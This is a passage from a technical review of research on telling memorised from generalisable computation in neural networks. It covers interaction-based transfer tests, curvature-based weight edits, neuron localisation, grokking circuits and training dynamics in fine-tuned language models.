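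|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 14.6% | 59.8% | about 92.1% | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Phase 2 | 39.7% | 77.4% | about 10.3% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Phase 3 | 50.2% | 99.2% | about 10.0% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

High-order effect was lost in phase 1, as we would expect if most of it was useless on new data, although some of the low-order effect turned out to be unnecessary too.

Pruning might only make complex interactions seem to disappear. Removing parameters shifts every score a little, and these shifts are amplified in interactions of higher order. If each score moves independently by about 0.05, an interaction of order 1 typically changes by 0.07 and one of order 6 by 0.4. Even if the network behaves almost as before, that is enough to push many complex interactions below the threshold or reverse their sign. Li and colleagues could measure this effect by adding random shifts of the same size to the original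 network's scores and counting how many interactions survive. They also used a version of the joint extraction method by Chen and colleagues, which favours agreement between the original and pruned networks, so the shares of interactions counted as preserved may be too high.

They then removed single parts from ten larger models: four language models, three ResNets and three vision transformers. Each time they either skipped one block of layers or deleted 3% to 15% of the hidden dimensions at random. They called the removed part sensitive if the test loss rose by more than a threshold of 0.25 to 1.0, depending on the model.

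| | Insensitive parts | Sensitive parts |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order effect preserved | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| High-order effect preserved | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Generalisable effect removed | 0.1 | 0.35 |

This is the best of the published checks, because the labels and the outcome come from separate measurements. Li and colleagues labelled interactions by comparing each model with another, and measured sensitivity by the pruned model's test loss. The labels also seem to provide information beyond an interaction's order. Removing an insensitive part reduced the low-order effect by 30% but the generalisable effect by only 10%, even though generalisable interactions are mostly low-order.

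Strength could explain this difference. A strong interaction is more likely to exceed the threshold both in a second network and after pruning. Strong interactions would therefore tend to be labelled generalisable and to survive pruning, whether or not they generalise. A fair comparison would compare interactions labelled generalisable with equally strong ones of the same order that failed the reference test.

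Showing cause is harder than showing correlation. Li and colleagues call the removal of low-order interactions that don't cancel "the direct cause" of the performance loss, and later describe the removal of generalisable interactions more cautiously as "a primary factor". Part of this claim follows from arithmetic, because the loss depends on the score and the score is a sum of effects. A large rise in loss therefore requires a change in effects that don't cancel. But this doesn't show that generalisable effects matter more than other effects of the same size.

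Removing a sensitive part also reduces both low-order and high-order effects more than removing an insensitive part does, so the loss of generalisable effect comes with other damage. To separate the two, Li and colleagues could compare parts whose removal eliminates the same total effect but different amounts of generalisable effect. If the test loss tracks the amount of generalisable effect removed, the generalisable label helps explain it beyond the total effect removed. An experiment that changes what the network learns would give stronger evidence, and their preliminary co-training study is a step towards one.

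### Controls with a known answer

Pass rates from the reference test are hard to interpret without knowing the highest and lowest rates to expect. Researchers could estimate the highest rate by training two networks on the same data with different random seeds. Both networks see the same patterns, so any disagreement comes from chance in training or from the extraction. To estimate the lowest rate, researchers could shuffle the labels in both halves of a dataset and train one network on each half. No rule about the labels can then carry over from one half to the other, so any remaining agreement comes from chance, the joint extraction or shared reactions to masked inputs.

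A measured pass rate could then be placed on a scale between the two:

adjusted rate = (measured − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Zhang and colleagues measured 42.7% for positive effects. The adjusted rate would be 62% with a floor of 15% and a ceiling of 60%, but 14% with a floor of 35% and a ceiling of 90%, so the same measurement would support opposite conclusions about the classifier.

Cheng and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and He and colleagues do not report such a ceiling. The nearest result is in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, which compares networks with the same architecture and training data but different parameters in their early layers. It finds that the complex, cancelling interactions appear on completely different samples in each network. This suggests that two networks rarely memorise the same things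 even when they train on the same data. But the paper compares sets of samples, which it picks by the complexity and cancellation of their interactions, so it doesn't give a pass rate for the interactions themselves.

Work by He and colleagues provides a partial floor. They compared networks with random parameters to trained reference networks and found that most interactions failed the test. But an untrained network is an easy case. A network that has fitted shuffled labels makes predictions as confident as a normal network's, and its interactions have large effects, which makes accidental matches more likely. The experiments with wrong labels in earlier sections don't cover this case either, because they changed only some of the labels and looked at the order of the interactions.

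The need for a ceiling is clearest at high orders. Li and colleagues describe interactions of order 4 and above as "almost entirely non-generalizable", yet about a third of the order-6 effect passed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used two networks of the same design, whereas Li and colleagues compared image classifiers of different designs and language models from different families or generations. Complex interactions may depend more on a network's design than simple ones do, so many could fail Li and colleagues' test for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

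Researchers could count errors directly by using artificial data. They could generate a table with ten columns in which the label follows two rules, one that combines columns 1 and 2 and one that combines columns 3 to 6. They would then give a few training rows a rare combination in columns 7 and 8 and a random label. A good method should classify both rules as generalisable and the rare combinations as memorised. The four-column rule matters most because a method that equates complexity with noise will misclassify it. None of the three papers with published checks includes such a test.

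These papers also include no independent replication of the sorting. Kang and colleagues, the outside group from Berkeley and Santa Barbara, confirmed that interactions are sparse but did not sort them. He, Cheng and Li and their colleagues all worked with Quanshi Zhang and Junpeng Zhang, and their papers cite no outside replication, though one may exist elsewhere. Until an independent group repeats the main results with its own code and masking values, agreement among these papers could partly reflect their shared methods.

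### A shared shortcut and a rare fact

We would make two kinds of mistake if we used even a perfect transfer test to decide what a network has learned. One concerns shortcuts that predict the answer only within one dataset, such as the green railing behind the zoo's flamingos.

A hypothetical classifier is trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Technicians at hospital A put a small metal token in the corner of each image, and 80% of the patients there have pneumonia. Hospital B uses no token, and 10% of its patients have the disease. On the log-odds scale, these rates are 1.4 and −2.2, so a network that relies on the token can add 3.6 to the score for pneumonia whenever the token is present.

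Like the railing, the token appears in both halves of a random split, so its interaction passes the reference test. The checks described above would also support labelling the interaction generalisable. Deleting its effect from the sum would raise the test loss, and so would pruning the part of the network that detects the token. The mistake shows up only at a third hospital that puts tokens on all its images. Even if 10% of that hospital's patients have pneumonia, the classifier starts every patient at a probability of 80%, before using any evidence from the lungs.

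Rare facts lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a language model is trained on one document saying that the bridge in a small town opened in 1911, and learns an interaction between the bridge's name and the word "opened" that raises the score for "1911". The date is correct, and the interaction would help with future questions about when the bridge opened. But a reference network trained on other documents has not learned the date, so the interaction fails the comparison. Deleting it would also leave the test loss unchanged unless the test set mentioned the bridge.

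The number of copies matters more here than the truth of the statement. If k documents contain it and researchers divide the documents at random into two equal halves, the chance that both halves contain at least one copy is

1 − 2^(1 − k)

This is zero for one document, 50% for two, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. Even if a network can learn a statement from one copy, a true date that appears once can never pass, while a false date copied by ten websites almost always can.

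Transfer and knowledge therefore divide interactions differently:

| | Holds in the world | Does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the transfer test | red plumage and a long beak | the metal token |
| Fails the transfer test | the opening date of the bridge | the beak and the reeds |

A second network trained on the same collection can help researchers choose the row but not the column. To choose the column, they need evidence from outside the collection, such as X-rays from the third hospital or the town's own records of the bridge.

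## Sorting weights, neurons and circuits instead of interactions

Interactions describe how a network's output depends on its input, but not which parts of the network produce that dependence. Subtracting an interaction from the score, as He and colleagues did, does not change the weights, so the network will produce the same interaction the next time it runs. To remove a memorised pattern permanently, researchers have to find it inside the network. They have tried to sort directions in the weights, single neurons, and circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out one computation.

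### Weight directions

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split these matrices into simple components and sort them by the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum of the loss, changing the weights by a small distance t in some direction raises the loss by about

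½ · h · t²

where h is the curvature in that direction. If h is large, a small change does a lot of damage. If h is close to zero, the direction is flat and the change hardly matters.

Earlier studies had found high curvature around memorised examples, because exact recall breaks easily when the weights change. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, which makes low curvature the sign of possible memorisation instead. In a network with 1,000 training examples, a direction that all of them rely on might have a curvature of 1 on each example, and therefore an average of 1. A direction that only helps the network recall one mislabelled photograph might have a curvature of 100 on that photograph and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.1.

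Computing this curvature exactly is impractical for all but the smallest networks, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, it needs two averages over a sample of data:

A = average of a · aᵀ

G = average of g · gᵀ

Here a is the vector of inputs to the matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The main eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the inputs are largest, and those of G are the output directions that affect the loss most. Pairing eigenvector i of G with eigenvector j of A gives one component of W. Its approximate curvature is λᵢ · μⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues.

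To edit the network, Merullo and colleagues rank all the pairs by this product, keep the highest until those make up a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero. If four pairs had curvatures of 50, 30, 15 and 5 and the share was 75%, they would keep the first two. The ranking doesn't require a list of memorised examples, although they used one to choose which layers to edit.

They tested the edit on a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, after training it on ImageNet photographs, 10% of which had random labels. They compared it with an edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the components of a matrix by their size and ignores curvature.

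| | Random labels reproduced | True labels recovered on those images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| SVD edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

This is a stronger result than deleting interactions from the sum, which left the test loss almost unchanged. The edited network also gives the true label for two thirds of the images with random labels, so it had learned features that fit those images, but memorisation had overridden them. The edit doesn't undo all the damage, since the same kind of network reached 77.2% on new images when trained without random labels.

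### Recitation, arithmetic and reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They collected passages for which the model, given 64 tokens (words or parts of words), produced the next 48 exactly. After the edit, it could recite 3.4% of them. The edit did not target historical quotations, but the model's recall of those also fell, from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from examples of what to forget, reduced recitation of the passages to 6.0%, but the model still recalled 60.0% of the quotations.

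The curvature itself may matter less in this model than these figures suggest, because the SVD edit did about as well, with 3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations remaining. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the vision transformer, and for quotations in a smaller 1-billion-parameter language model. All the edits also made the 7B model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature edit.

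The edit affected some abilities far more than others:

| Ability | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |

In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

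Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or whether exact calculation depends on specialised directions. The second possibility shows a limit of the sorting rule, because average curvature measures how widely the network uses a direction, not whether the direction generalises. If only one text in 1,000 needs a particular arithmetic rule, the direction behind it will have a low average curvature even if the rule works on every sum. This could be tested by estimating the curvature again from a sample with much more arithmetic. If the model could then still do arithmetic after the edit, the earlier loss would have come from the choice of sample.

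Facts follow the same pattern. Accuracy changed little on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% on companies and their chief executives, which is among the rarest relations. The frequency ranking is approximate because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) instead confine new edits to low-curvature directions so that the edits don't disturb what a model can already do. If rare facts depend on the same directions, these edits could overwrite the facts while barely changing the average loss.

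Curvature is also less useful for single examples than for whole models. According to *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), a closely related kind of edit can't delete chosen pieces of information. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures curvature in image generators with respect to the image instead of the weights. A gap between the curvature on training and validation images marked when a model began to memorise, but the curvature at a single image did not show how many copies of it were in the training set.

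### Layers and neurons

Many researchers believed that early layers learn general features and the last few layers memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, using image classifiers trained with wrong labels on 10% of the images. In one experiment, they reset a single layer to its random starting values, froze the others, and retrained that layer using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the layer had not been retrained on those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels.

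They then looked for the neurons behind each image's prediction by repeatedly switching off the neuron that mattered most to that image and least to the others, until the prediction changed. In convolutional layers, they switched off a whole channel, which detects one feature across the image. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. In both cases, the neurons were scattered over many layers. Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation is confined to a few neurons, though not to particular layers.

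The count of 5.1 may reflect how fragile a wrong label is. If most of a network pushes a mislabelled photograph of a cat towards "cat", the wrong answer "truck" may win by a small margin, and a small disturbance will flip it regardless of where the network stores the label. Comparing mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones that have the same margin would separate the effect of fragility from that of localisation. The count is still useful for finding bad labels. Ranking images by it placed a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one 89% of the time, compared with 87% and 93% for two existing methods.

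*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained language models on wrong labels in 12 classification tasks and found that the layers involved in memorising them differed from task to task. Maini and colleagues had similarly found that the important layers changed with the network and the dataset. A rule that sorts by layer would therefore need recalibrating for each task.

### Grokking and the Fourier circuit

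Researchers know the exact general rule for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 positions and trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

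Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of wₖ times the number, where

wₖ = 2πk / P

and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past 113 simply means going around the circle again. The network does this with standard trigonometric identities, such as

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) · cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) · sin(wₖb)

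Finally, it scores each possible answer c by adding up

cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

One frequency would not be enough to distinguish the correct answer clearly. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's score of 1. With five equally weighted frequencies, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, while the correct one scores 5.

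To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful.

They used the circuit to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

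| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | continues to fall | levels off | drops suddenly |

The general circuit thus grows for thousands of passes while the test loss does not improve. The loss then drops suddenly when training removes the memorised solution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on a smaller clock with 31 positions and also found that the circuit becomes concentrated during the delay, together with the general computation.

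Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because they have to know which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict when the transition will happen.

The same structure helps to sort neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained networks on modular addition with some wrong answers in the data and ranked the neurons by how strongly their weights concentrate on a few frequencies. As the least concentrated neurons were removed, the networks gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Removing the most concentrated neurons had the reverse effect. In this task, general and memorised computation can occupy largely separate neurons.

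### Why training replaces the memorised solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights, to explain why a network can keep changing after it fits its training data. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn, the network memorises first. Training can then reduce the total penalty by shifting weight to the general circuit.

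Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a circuit that adds correctly already handles it. Suppose memorisation needs 0.05 units of squared weight per example, and the general circuit needs 100 units in total. Memorising 1,000 examples then takes 50 units, less than the general circuit, but memorising 4,000 takes 200. Both circuits need 100 units at 2,000 examples, and Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

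They tested the argument by measuring the two kinds of circuit separately. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence as the dataset grew. Networks that used almost nothing but the trigonometric circuit needed equally large weights at every dataset size.

Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. No one had reported this "ungrokking" before they observed it. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell sharply once the dataset was small enough, and the strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, as they had predicted. Close to the critical size, at least six of 200 runs settled at partial generalisation, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%.

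Generalisation therefore depends partly on how much data supports a rule. A network can lose even a correct rule it has already learned if later training contains too few examples of it.

Weight decay is the weak point of the theory. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can happen without it, and suggest that other features of training may also favour efficient circuits. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone measures those other effects. Newer results increase the pressure:

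- *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking in modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the overall size of the weights kept rising.
- *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained without weight decay for much longer and found that generalisation eventually collapsed on the original dataset. Ungrokking requires a smaller dataset, so the theory doesn't cover this case.
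- *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) is more favourable. It supports a central role for weight decay, and attributes most of the difference in grokking speed between transformers and simpler networks to the optimiser and regularisation.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites surveys that conclude that several mechanisms can coexist. Circuit efficiency is probably one of them, and the best evidence for it comes from small networks trained with weight decay. Modular addition has one general and one memorising group of circuits with nothing in between, but Varma and colleagues doubt that real tasks divide so neatly. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar and facts, with a wide range of efficiencies.

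### When the same parts do both

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found much less separation in two other tasks. They trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. The networks learned in the opposite order to grokking. In the addition task, they answered even the mislabelled examples correctly by step 4,000, with about 100% accuracy, and memorised the wrong answers only later.

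The correct calculation also remained after memorisation. When Du and colleagues read off the most likely answer from the third of four layers, it was correct for about half of the mislabelled sums and matched the memorised wrong answer for about 10%. By the fourth layer, the memorised answer had almost completely replaced the correct one.

This could mean that the network calculates the answer and then ignores it, so Du and colleagues tested whether memorisation depends on the calculation. To calculate the answer to the question about Adam, a network first has to identify his mentor. It could recall a memorised wrong answer without this step, by linking the answer directly to the question. Yet when they removed the information about the mentor from the network's internal values, the network became considerably worse at recalling wrong answers, and its ability to answer new questions correctly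 declined even more.

In the addition task, one neuron responded to sums in certain ranges both before and after memorisation. But on 3536 + 4028, which was mislabelled as 6108, its activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 after. The neuron kept its general function but gained an exception for this example, so deleting it would have removed both. Restoring the pre-memorisation activations throughout a layer removed much of the memorisation and hardly affected new sums.

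Large language models show similar overlap. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier research that found the recitation of whole paragraphs spread over many triggers and entangled with general language ability. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that neurons that localisation methods link to one memorised passage also contribute to general language tasks, and that removing them often affects other memorised passages. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) did isolate circuits for recitation. It found that circuits that start a recitation can also continue it, but circuits that only continue it can't start one. This distinguishes two stages of recitation, which is a different problem from separating memorised from general computation.

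Label noise thus led to different arrangements in modular addition and four-digit addition. The networks differ in design and training, so it isn't clear which difference matters. But the results rule out a general assumption that each neuron belongs to one kind or the other.

### How the units compare

| Unit | Can researchers remove it? | Is there a known right answer? | Does it work on language models? | What happens to rare facts? |
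|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | only from the sum of effects | not in the published checks of the sorting | yes, usually with about ten input variables | they can fail the transfer test |
| Weight directions | yes | yes, with random labels | yes, at 7 billion parameters | the edit damages them most |
| Neurons | yes, often with side effects | yes, with wrong labels | partly, because of overlap | unusual examples suffer |
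| Circuits | yes, in modular addition | yes, the rule itself | for recitation, but without a full account | modular addition has none |

Weight directions have the best evidence so far for removing recited text from a language model. Interactions are better suited to explaining a single output in terms of the input. They also have an advantage when the same neurons produce both memorised and general effects, because the two effects can still get different labels.

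Rare facts have caused problems for every kind of unit that researchers have tested on them. When Maini and colleagues trained networks to confine memorisation to chosen neurons and then switched these off, most of the correctly labelled images that the networks could no longer classify correctly were ambiguous or unusual. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a useful network needs both rules and memorised facts, such as the capital of France. Circuit efficiency does not solve this problem. No general rule yields the name of a capital, so the network lacks a more efficient circuit to replace the memorised one.

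Modular addition could also serve as a test for interactions, and it reveals a blind spot. Consider a network that has memorised the training pair (40, 90), for which the correct answer is 17. With either number masked, an ideal network can only guess, so its score is about −4.7, the log-odds of one in 113. With both visible, it might give the right answer a probability of 99%, which is a score of 4.6. The AND effect of the pair is then

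4.6 + 4.7 + 4.7 − 4.7 = 9.3

and neither number has an effect on its own.

A network that had learned the Fourier circuit from other pairs would have the same scores on this input, and therefore the same interaction. If it served as the reference network, the memorised interaction would pass the transfer test. This result would correctly show that the effect is valid beyond the training data, but it would not show that the target network had learned to add. On pairs outside the target network's training set, only the reference network, after grokking, would have this interaction. Researchers therefore need to extract interactions on unseen inputs as well, or look for the circuit inside the target network.

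## Following both kinds through training to decide when to stop

Developers often decide when to stop training by measuring the loss on validation data, examples they hold back from training. When this loss stops falling, they end the run and keep the best saved copy of the network, which is called early stopping. Some researchers propose using interactions to make the same decision.

Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. From each checkpoint they extract interactions on the same fixed inputs, add up the positive and negative effects at each order, and plot the totals beside the loss gap. If they have a reference network, they can also split each total into a generalisable and a non-generalisable part.

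In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues followed both kinds of interaction in a VGG-16 image classifier over 256 epochs, or passes through the Tiny-ImageNet training set. They used 200 validation images, one from each class. Because a network's scores grow during training, they divided the strength at each order by the average strength per order.

The resulting curves show each order's share of the total strength, but not the total itself. Suppose the order-5 effects have a combined strength of 2 throughout training, while the total over all orders grows from 10 to 40. The share of order 5 then falls from 20% to 5%, although the network has removed none of these effects. Tracking some training images would also help, because memorised interactions like the one between beak and reeds rarely appear on validation images.

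### Two phases

These curves usually show a two-phase pattern that Zhang, Lin and colleagues described two years earlier in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024). They trained seven kinds of network on photographs, handwritten digits, film reviews and 3D point clouds for 512 epochs. Before training, when their parameters were random, the networks had mostly middle-order effects. In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order effects shrank and low-order ones grew, until most networks had only the lowest orders left. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of higher and higher order.

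*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) reports the same two phases. Both phases also appeared in the 2026 VGG-16 run, where interactions of orders 1 and 2 dominated after eight epochs and already passed the reference test at a high rate.

The loss gap starts to widen at about the time the second phase begins. This is partly by definition, because Zhang and colleagues ended the first phase at the epoch when the gap begins to grow. The alignment is therefore weaker evidence that the second phase is overfitting than it may appear. They did find that most networks had lost their high-order effects by that epoch. Dating the turning point from the interactions alone and then comparing it with the loss curves would give more convincing evidence.

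They also don't claim that everything learned in the second phase is harmful, since test accuracy still rises.

The model of training noise from the section on complexity suggests why orders should rise even without overfitting. In that model, noise of variance σ² reduces a single interaction of order m to 1 / (1 + 4^m · σ²) of its full effect. If the noise fades as training settles down, the orders become usable one after another:

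| Noise variance σ² | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 5 | Order 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 38% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 98% | 49% | 1.5% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 60% |

The calculation is the same for a genuine interaction and a memorised one. A network that learned only correct rules would also learn the simple ones before the complex ones, so we can't decide when to stop training from rising interaction order alone.

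### Three phases, and a falling share

He and colleagues used the reference test to follow generalisation more directly. At each checkpoint they computed H, the generalisable share of the total interaction strength, and they divided training into three phases. In the first phase, the network loses its initial noise and learns simple interactions that mostly pass the test, so H rises. In the second phase, it learns interactions of all orders, but the newer ones pass less often. The test loss keeps falling, but more slowly than the training loss. In the third phase, the network learns almost only high-order interactions that fail the test, while the test loss stays flat or rises.

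A stopping rule matters most in the second phase, but H is a misleading guide there. Suppose a network has a total strength of 10 at epoch 20, of which 8 is generalisable, and a total of 20 at epoch 40, of which 13 is generalisable. H has dropped from 80% to 65%, but stopping at its peak would mean losing the 5 units of generalisable strength gained since then.

Stopping at the start of the third phase makes more sense, but He and colleagues describe that phase partly by its test loss, which a developer can already see. They say interactions can identify the onset of overfitting accurately enough for early stopping, but they do not stop any network by this rule. They also acknowledge that they have no theory of why the three phases occur.

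### When overfitting begins for one sample

A single stopping point applies to every sample, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a deep network starts to overfit different training samples at different times. They argue that the order of the interactions and the cancellation among them can show when this happens for each sample. To identify that time, researchers would have to decide how high an order, or how much cancellation, is too much.

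*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* follows up this idea. It defines confusing samples as those that a network classifies through non-generalisable interactions, and finds that these samples account for most of the change in the overfitting phase. To identify them, it uses the average order of a sample's interactions, weighted by strength:

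average order = Σ m · J(m) / Σ J(m)

where J(m) is the total absolute effect at order m. A sample with strengths of 4 at order 1, 2 at order 2 and 2 at order 6 has an average order of (4 + 4 + 12) / 8 = 2.5.

This measures complexity, so a sample can count as confusing even if all its interactions would pass a transfer test. It also does not account for cancellation, on the grounds that high-order interactions rarely occur without cancelling. Some confusing samples had so many simple interactions alongside the complex ones that the network classified them with high confidence, and loss alone would not identify these samples.

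Networks with different early layers had different confusing samples, as described in the section on checking the sorting. More surprisingly, two ResNet-56 classifiers that shared their early layers had similar confusing samples even when they trained on separate sets of 1,000 images, and sharing only the first layer was enough.

The result suggests that a sample's complexity depends largely on how the early layers represent it, whereas we would expect memorised interactions to depend heavily on the training images. Part of the similarity may come from the method, which masks image patches inside the network, so two networks with the same early layers can receive exactly the same masked values. Repeating the experiment with masks on the original pixels would show how much of the similarity remains.

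Because of the dependence on early layers, a list of overfitted samples from one training run may be useless for early stopping in the next, even with the same data and design. Developers would have to repeat the analysis for each run.

### Fine-tuning language models

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on prompts with model answers. They tracked interactions in five models:

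| Dataset | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | legal questions | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k | 15,000 instructions with responses | Gemma-3-4B |

The developers had already tuned all the models to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices (here of rank 8). They trained for 30 epochs with 64 examples per step, and extracted interactions between prompt words that affect the first token of the answer.

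They then sorted the interactions by what happened to them. With Ω(t) for the set of salient interactions after t training steps,

- removed interactions are in Ω(0) but not in Ω(t);
- preserved interactions have been in Ω at every checkpoint from 0 to t;
- new interactions are all the others in Ω(t).

Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, cancelled out almost completely, and almost never appeared with the same sign in a reference model. The preserved ones were mostly low-order, and in most cases over half of their strength was generalisable. A few new interactions emerged early and were fairly good. Many more emerged later, as the loss gap grew, and these had higher orders, cancelled out more and agreed less with the reference model.

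Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that this useful stage is very short, and that further training mostly adds overfitted interactions. They suggest that interactions could be a better criterion for early stopping and that large fine-tuning datasets may add little.

Some of the contrast between the three groups follows from their definitions. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and an interaction has an effect of 0.11 at the start, 0.09 at step 500 and 0.11 at step 1,000. It counts as preserved, then as removed, and finally as new, although it has hardly changed. Interactions can leave the preserved group but never return to it, so weak ones whose effects stay near the threshold gradually accumulate in the new group. As with pruning, strong interactions are also more likely to survive and to match a reference model.

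Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference models on the same data, which should make memorised interactions more likely to pass. Most late interactions still failed, so this bias doesn't explain the decline in agreement. However, late interactions could also fail because each model has learned the task in its own way.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted the answers to test prompts from one group of interactions at a time. The preserved and early new interactions gave a lower loss than the removed and late new ones. This mostly repeats the finding about cancellation, because if the effects in a group cancel completely, they add up to a score of 0, which gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, whatever patterns the interactions represent.

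At 64 examples per step, 1,000 steps amount to 64,000 examples, more than the whole of GoEmotions. If Zhang and colleagues trained on most of that dataset, one pass took 700 to 900 steps. The late stage would then begin soon after the model started to see the same comments again, and include almost 29 further passes. Overfitting is not very surprising after that much repetition. It also doesn't show that a larger dataset would add little, because more data would mean fewer repetitions for the same number of steps.

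The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, changes at the same time. Zhang and colleagues raised it gradually over the first tenth of training, or more than 2,000 steps on GoEmotions, so at step 1,000 it would still have been below half its peak. The end of the denoising stage might therefore depend on the learning-rate schedule, on repetition or on the model itself. Varying the dataset size and the schedule separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

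### When longer fine-tuning helps

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about early checkpoints. They were responding to 2025 claims that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, generalises. They fine-tuned models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects as well.

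After one epoch, the models were much better at mathematics, but they had improved little on several other tasks and had become worse at some. With further training, they recovered on many of these tasks and eventually did better than before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues call this "dip-and-recovery". A developer who looked only at the first epoch would have concluded that fine-tuning does not generalise.

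They also compared repetition with variety. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent. Each fine-tuned version took 640 training steps, with 32 examples per step in the second and third rows and 256 in the last:

| | Mathematics (AIME24) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
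| 20,000 examples, once | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, eight times | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
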